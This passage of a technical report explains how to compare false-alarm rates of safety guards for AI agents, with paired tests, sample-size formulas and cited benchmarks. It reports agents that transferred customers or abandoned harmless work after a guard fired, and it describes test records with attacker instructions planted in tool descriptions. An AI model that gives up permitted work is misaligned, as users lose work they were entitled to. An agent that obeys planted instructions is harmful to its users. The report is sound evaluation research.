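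Hashemi Rad and colleagues counted how often agents gave up and transferred the customer to a human. In one version of their test, the user starts with a legitimate task and then attempts an unrelated attack. Without a guard, two agents transferred the customer before finishing the legitimate task in 1 and 2 of 353 conversations. With the language-model guard, they did so in 19 and 29. The researchers exclude these conversations from the attack results, so part of the guard's apparent protection comes from agents that transferred the customer before the attack began.

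Agents also abandon work when they could have continued. *AgentGuard* (2026) adds 15 guardrails, learned from earlier failures, to a coding agent. Reviewers found 55 runs in which the guardrails kept the agent from doing some harmless work, and in 29 of those, they also made the run safer. The average number of tool calls rose by only 4.1%, from 21.8 to 22.7, so retries added little. The larger problem was agents that stopped after a guardrail fired when they could still have done part of the task.

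In Wang and colleagues' household tasks, task completion fell roughly in proportion to the false-alarm rate, as it would if each false alarm made the agent fail the whole task.

An average loss can hide a much larger one for some users. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a system that denies an agent any permission not declared in advance for the add-on it is using. With the system on, agents completed 6.5% fewer harmless tasks overall, which the paper describes as small. Completion didn't change on Claude Code or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, so the whole loss came from the third agent, Codex. If the three agents ran equally often and succeeded about equally often without the system, Codex completed nearly 20% fewer harmless tasks with it.

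## Which comparisons hold and how to test them

A customer choosing between two guards wants to know which one raises fewer false alarms for the same protection. Comparing their published rates seldom shows this, but a fairly simple experiment can.

### The strongest design

To compare two safety classifiers, a tester runs both on the same harmless and harmful actions, with the same labels, and gives both the same information about each action. The tester counts false alarms in the same unit for both, such as single tool calls, and treats missing verdicts the same way. A difference between the two false-alarm rates then can't come from the test cases or the counting.

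Two guards can have different false-alarm rates because one is stricter, so they should also be compared at the same miss rate, meaning the share of harmful actions they fail to flag. Suppose the customer accepts a miss rate of 10%. The tester uses one batch of cases to find the threshold at which each guard misses 10%, then measures false alarms at those thresholds on a new batch. Setting the thresholds accurately takes many harmful cases. If a guard misses 10 of 100, its true miss rate could be between 6% and 17%, so two guards with that same result may still differ in strictness.

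If customers will run the guards at different settings, the tester should compare the whole ROC curves. A guard whose curve is higher everywhere is better at any setting, but if the curves cross, each guard is better over part of the range. Some guards return only a verdict and have no threshold to adjust. One of these is clearly better than another if it has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms. Otherwise the choice depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

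Recorded actions make it easy to test two guards on identical cases. With a live agent, the first block changes what the agent does next, so the guards then check different actions. Measuring lost work still requires live runs, but only the tasks are the same for both guards in those runs, so the tester should count by task rather than by action.

### A paired test

Suppose guards H and J each review the same 1,000 harmless actions. H blocks 12 and J blocks 20, including 10 that both guards block.

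| | J blocks | J allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H blocks | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| H allows | 10 | 978 | 988 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 12 actions on which the guards disagree. If both guards were equally prone to false alarms, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) ÷ 2¹² = 0.039

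The numbers in brackets are how many ways 12 tosses can give zero, one or two heads. The p-value of about 0.04 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test gives some evidence that H raises fewer false alarms.

Both guards judged the same 1,000 actions, so neither got a harder set than the other. A paired analysis accounts for this and gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Treating the results as separate samples of 1,000 widens the interval to about −0.3 to 1.9 and gives p = 0.15, which would suggest that the difference could easily be chance.

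The result of the paired test also depends on how many actions both guards blocked. If H and J still blocked 12 and 20 actions, the test would give p = 0.15 if they had only 4 in common, and p = 0.008 if J had blocked all 12 of H's. A reader who knows only the rates, 1.2% and 2.0%, therefore can't run the test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare models publish the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. For two guards, the four inner cells of the table are enough.

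Comparing six guards means testing 15 pairs, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair, including any the user doesn't report. One correction it offers, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of the 15 p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ 15, or 0.0033, for any difference to count as significant. The difference between H and J would not pass this test.

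### How many harmless actions a test needs

Low rates are expensive to tell apart. For two guards tested on separate samples, with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of harmless actions each guard needs is about:

n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level. For rates of 0.4% and 0.8%, n is about 5,800 actions per guard, which would produce around 23 false alarms from one and 47 from the other. With 1,000 actions each, the expected counts are 4 and 8, and the tester would probably miss the twofold difference.

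The test needs fewer actions if both guards judge the same ones and some of their false alarms overlap. If three-quarters of the better guard's false alarms are also false alarms for the other guard, about 2,900 actions are enough. If the guards have no false alarms in common, each guard must still judge nearly 6,000.

Both figures assume independent actions. For actions that cluster in sessions, the usual correction multiplies the sample size by:

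1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of actions per session and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a session. It is 0 when the actions are independent and 1 when the guard treats all the actions in a session alike. With 50 actions a session and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The 5,800 actions become about 20,000 for each guard, from some 400 sessions. Taking only 10 actions from each session lowers the factor to 1.45, so about 8,500 actions would do, but they would have to come from 850 sessions.

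Clustering affects the paired test too. If J's 10 extra false alarms all came from one session in which it misread the user's instruction, they are little more than one piece of evidence, and p = 0.04 is far too low. A tester can account for this by repeatedly drawing whole sessions at random with replacement and recalculating the difference each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, because its test contains several paraphrases of each. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. Ignoring a factor of 3.45 would make standard errors 46% too small.

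### Several approval systems on the same tasks

The comparison in Wu and colleagues' *Shall We Approve?* comes close to the strongest design. It uses 102 matched pairs of tasks, measuring the false-alarm rate on the harmless task in each pair and the catch rate on the dangerous one. The table shows how often each guard blocked the command that completes the task.

| Guard | Blocked in harmless twins | Blocked in dangerous tasks |
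|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 2.0% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 1.0% | 84.3% |

The two columns are almost identical for the five guards that don't observe what a command does. These guards couldn't tell the dangerous command from the harmless one, so ranking them by false alarms only ranks them by how often they block anything. Comparing the share of tasks that ended in harm would have given a different impression, because the agent sometimes avoided the harm without help from a guard. With Auto mode, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with the 71.6% that Wu and colleagues measured with no guard, although Auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmful commands.

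The auto mode row can't support a claim about the product that Anthropic ships, because GPT-5.6 Luna stood in for the usual classifier model.

Wu and colleagues give a Wilson interval for each rate but no paired tests. A reader can still work out the range of possible p-values from the totals. Caper blocked 1 harmless twin and gpt-oss-safeguard blocked 16, so p is below 0.001 whether or not Caper's one block is among the 16. Auto mode blocked 4, so p is at least 0.25 for its comparison with Caper, and the test doesn't show that Caper raises fewer false alarms. TS-Guard blocked 9, so p for its comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard is between 0.016 and 0.23, depending on how many twins both blocked.

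These p-values are too low, because the 102 twins come from only 13 small projects. Each project has one dangerous version that deletes a file and another that overwrites it, and the harmless twins of these two versions appear to be the same task. If so, the set contains 51 different harmless tasks, each run twice. Verdicts on similar cases can cluster strongly. In one of Wu and colleagues' side experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna saw only the command, and its verdict depended almost entirely on the command's form. It blocked all 50 twins that ran a script or program directly and 3 of the 52 that used the build tool make.

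The choice of unit also changes the ranking. TS-Guard looks less intrusive than gpt-oss-safeguard in the table, which counts only the command that completes the task, but it looks far more intrusive when we count tasks with any blocked command. TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 177 of the 204 tasks, compared with 39 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Only 102 tasks are dangerous, so TS-Guard blocked something in at least 75 harmless ones. Some of those blocks may have been right, because an agent can propose a bad command during a harmless task.

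The clearest result comes from a test that changed only the information given to a single guard. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna review commands with a prediction of their effects, and then with a record of their actual effects from a trial run in a sandbox. Harm occurred in 4 dangerous tasks with the prediction and 8 with the record, so protection was close to equal, but false alarms fell from 63 of the 102 twins to 1. On these tasks, observing the effects prevented false alarms that reading the code more carefully did not.

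Their other benchmark, SABER, has no harmless twins, so it gives no false-alarm rate, but it shows that correcting labels can change how classifiers rank. Wu and colleagues corrected rules that had labeled some harmless runs as harmful. TS-Guard had a lower harm rate than gpt-oss-safeguard under the original rules (19.8% versus 21.4%) but a slightly higher one under the corrected rules (18.8% versus 18.6%). Caper had the lowest rate under both.

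### Whether rankings carry over

A false-alarm rate from one test won't hold elsewhere, but the ranking of guards will if harder cases raise every guard's rate in step. A guard that raises fewer false alarms than another on a benchmark should then raise fewer in the office too. The ranking can change when different cases are hard for different guards, as it did from test to test with the three versions of one guard.

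Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this on agents in *TraceSafe*, giving 13 general-purpose language models and 7 purpose-built guards records of agents calling tools. They took runs in which an agent had completed its task without error and edited one step, for example by planting an attacker's instruction in a tool's description or making the agent pass a secret key to a weather tool. The edits produced 12 kinds of flawed record, with about 90 of each, and the unedited originals served as the harmless cases. In Mozilla.ai's test a guard could separate the two groups by topic, but here it can't, because each flawed record keeps the tools and style of its original. However, the researchers cut the flawed records off at the edited step, which could still help a guard tell the groups apart.

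Chen and colleagues then compared the guards' scores with the same models' results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 with a test of spotting false statements about structured data, 0.63 with a coding test and 0.05 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, two randomly chosen guards have the same order on both tests with probability:

½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

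where ρ is now the correlation between the tests. That is 79% for a correlation of 0.79 and 52% for 0.05. A customer who ranked guards for agents by their resistance to jailbreaks would do barely better than by tossing a coin, and even the best predictor would put one pair in five in the wrong order. With at most 20 guards, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the 0.05 runs from about −0.4 to 0.5.

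The correlations show that overall accuracy can carry over between tests that demand a similar skill, here reading structured data, but they don't show whether false-alarm rates do too. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlations from F1 scores, and their test has about 1,080 flawed records but only about 90 harmless ones. If F1 covers the whole set, a guard that flagged every record would score 0.96, so false alarms hardly affect the score.

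Each false-alarm rate is 100% minus the accuracy on harmless records, which the study also reports. The three guards in the table judged the records with and without written definitions of the 12 flaws. Their catch rates are averages over the 12 flaws.

| Guard | No definitions: false-alarm rate | No definitions: catch rate | With definitions: false-alarm rate | With definitions: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
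| GPT-5 mini | 83% | 92% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61% | 73% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 14% | 4% | 18% |

On the same records, GPT-5 mini raises more false alarms than Gemini 3 Flash without the definitions and fewer with them. The ranking changes because the definitions made GPT-5 mini more lenient and Gemini 3 Flash stricter. A fair comparison uses the two settings in which both models catch 92% of the flawed records. The false-alarm rates there are 83% and 79%. With about 90 harmless records, chance could explain that difference, so neither model is clearly better.

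Chen and colleagues don't guarantee that the original records are safe in every setting, so some of these alarms may be justified. Some of the 12 flaws, such as a missing note on what type of value a tool expects, are closer to software faults than to dangers. The absolute rates are therefore weak evidence of how guards perform in daily use, but the reversal doesn't depend on them.

Rankings can also change within a single task. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Caper's designers) tested 18 guards on a language model's prompts, written reasoning and final answers. The test covers harmful text, not tool calls. The guards' average F1 score was 76% on prompts, 71% on answers and 66% on reasoning. WildGuard led Llama Guard 2 by 16 points on prompts but trailed it by 4 on reasoning. Llama Guard 2's lead on reasoning means little, because 46% of the reasoning texts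 were unsafe, and a guard that flagged every text would score 63%, about the same as Llama Guard 2.

Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models erred in the same direction at every stage, with much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates. A customer who finds a guard too strict at one stage therefore has some reason to expect the same at another.

A lower overall score also doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on both answers and reasoning, had a false-alarm rate of 14.8% on answers and 15.8% on reasoning, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Its miss rate rose from 10.6% on answers to 13.7% on reasoning, which is probably a real change.

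### Adjusting for different cases

Developers often can't share their test cases, because the cases contain customers' data or company code. Three adjustments can make their false-alarm rates more comparable, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

If both developers publish a rate for each kind of task, a reader can recalculate both overall rates for the same mix of tasks. Guards C and D from the earlier example had published rates of 8.1% and 3.8%. With equal shares of hardening and log reading, their rates become 5.3% and 8.0%, so C correctly has the lower rate. Reweighting assumes that tasks of the same kind are equally hard in both developers' test sets, and it can't help if one developer didn't test a kind of task.

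Developers can also add the same harmless actions, called anchor items, to their private sets. Suppose guard K has a false-alarm rate of 2% on its own developer's set and guard L has 8% on another, but on 500 shared actions K blocks 30 and L blocks 25. The fourfold gap then probably comes from differences between the sets, since K does no better than L on the shared actions. A paired test can compare the guards on those 500 actions. Applying the result to the rest of the two sets assumes that the anchors resemble the other cases and that neither developer tuned a guard on the anchors, which is harder to ensure once they are public.

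Developers can use a reference guard to compare classifiers without sharing cases. Each developer runs the same freely available guard, unchanged, on its own private set and publishes the guard's false-alarm rate. Suppose K has a false-alarm rate of 1% on a set where the reference guard has 2%, and L has 6% on a set where the reference guard has 12%. Each raises half as many false alarms as the reference guard, so the two look about equal.

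This assumes that a harder set affects every guard in the same way. The assumption fails for guards A and B in the earlier score model. With A as the reference, B looks worse than A on the routine set and better on the hard one. Both ratios are correct, but the ratio on one set can't be predicted from the ratio on the other.

A second reference guard provides a check. Going from the AgentDojo steps to the AgentHarm steps in the benchmark by Mou and colleagues, TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 7.4% to 46%, about sixfold, while ShieldAgent's rose from 54% to 91%, less than twofold. Ratios clearly don't work here. The score model offers another scale, which converts each false-alarm rate f into the distance between the average harmless case and the threshold:

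distance = Φ⁻¹(1 − f)

On this scale, harmless steps in the harder set, AgentHarm, are closer to the threshold than those in the easier set by 1.35 standard deviations for TS-Guard and 1.24 for ShieldAgent. These shifts are similar, so adjusting for difficulty on this scale would be reasonable for guards like these two. If the shifts differed substantially across several reference guards of different designs, no adjustment would be safe.

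None of these methods corrects for different rules about permission. If one developer counts an unrequested deletion as harmless and the other counts it as harmful, someone has to relabel a sample from each set under the same rule.

### What each claim requires

Showing that a guard got worse takes the same care as comparing two products. The tester has to run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and record any written policy for both. A rise in complaints or denials isn't enough evidence, because users may have started giving their agents riskier work.

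Language models can also give different verdicts on the same case from one run to the next. The drift study compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. Running the old version of a guard twice provides the same check. If 15 verdicts on harmless actions differ between those two runs, then 15 differences between the old and new versions are not evidence of a change.

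A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that a guard stayed the same, since a small test can miss a large change. The drift study therefore also uses equivalence tests, which require the tester to decide beforehand the largest difference that counts as no change. With a limit of 0.2 percentage points, the guard counts as unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

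| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "A raises fewer false alarms than B" | Both guards on the same harmless cases, with the same labels and unit, and a paired test that allows for clusters |
| "A is better than B" | The same evidence, plus equal miss rates, fewer errors of both kinds or a higher curve throughout |
| "A is better than B for any customer" | The same result on several sets that cover different kinds of work and different rules about permission |
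| "The guard got worse" | Old and new versions on the same saved cases, both error rates, and a repeat run of the old version |
| "The guard hasn't changed" | An interval for the difference that lies wholly within limits fixed beforehand |
| "The false-alarm rate is below 0.4%" | An interval whose upper end is below 0.4%, with a human review of the blocked cases |
| "Users will see this rate" | A random sample of those users' own actions, labelled by their rules, with the current version, policy and settings |
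| "Most of its alarms are wrong" | Labels for a random sample of alarms from real use |
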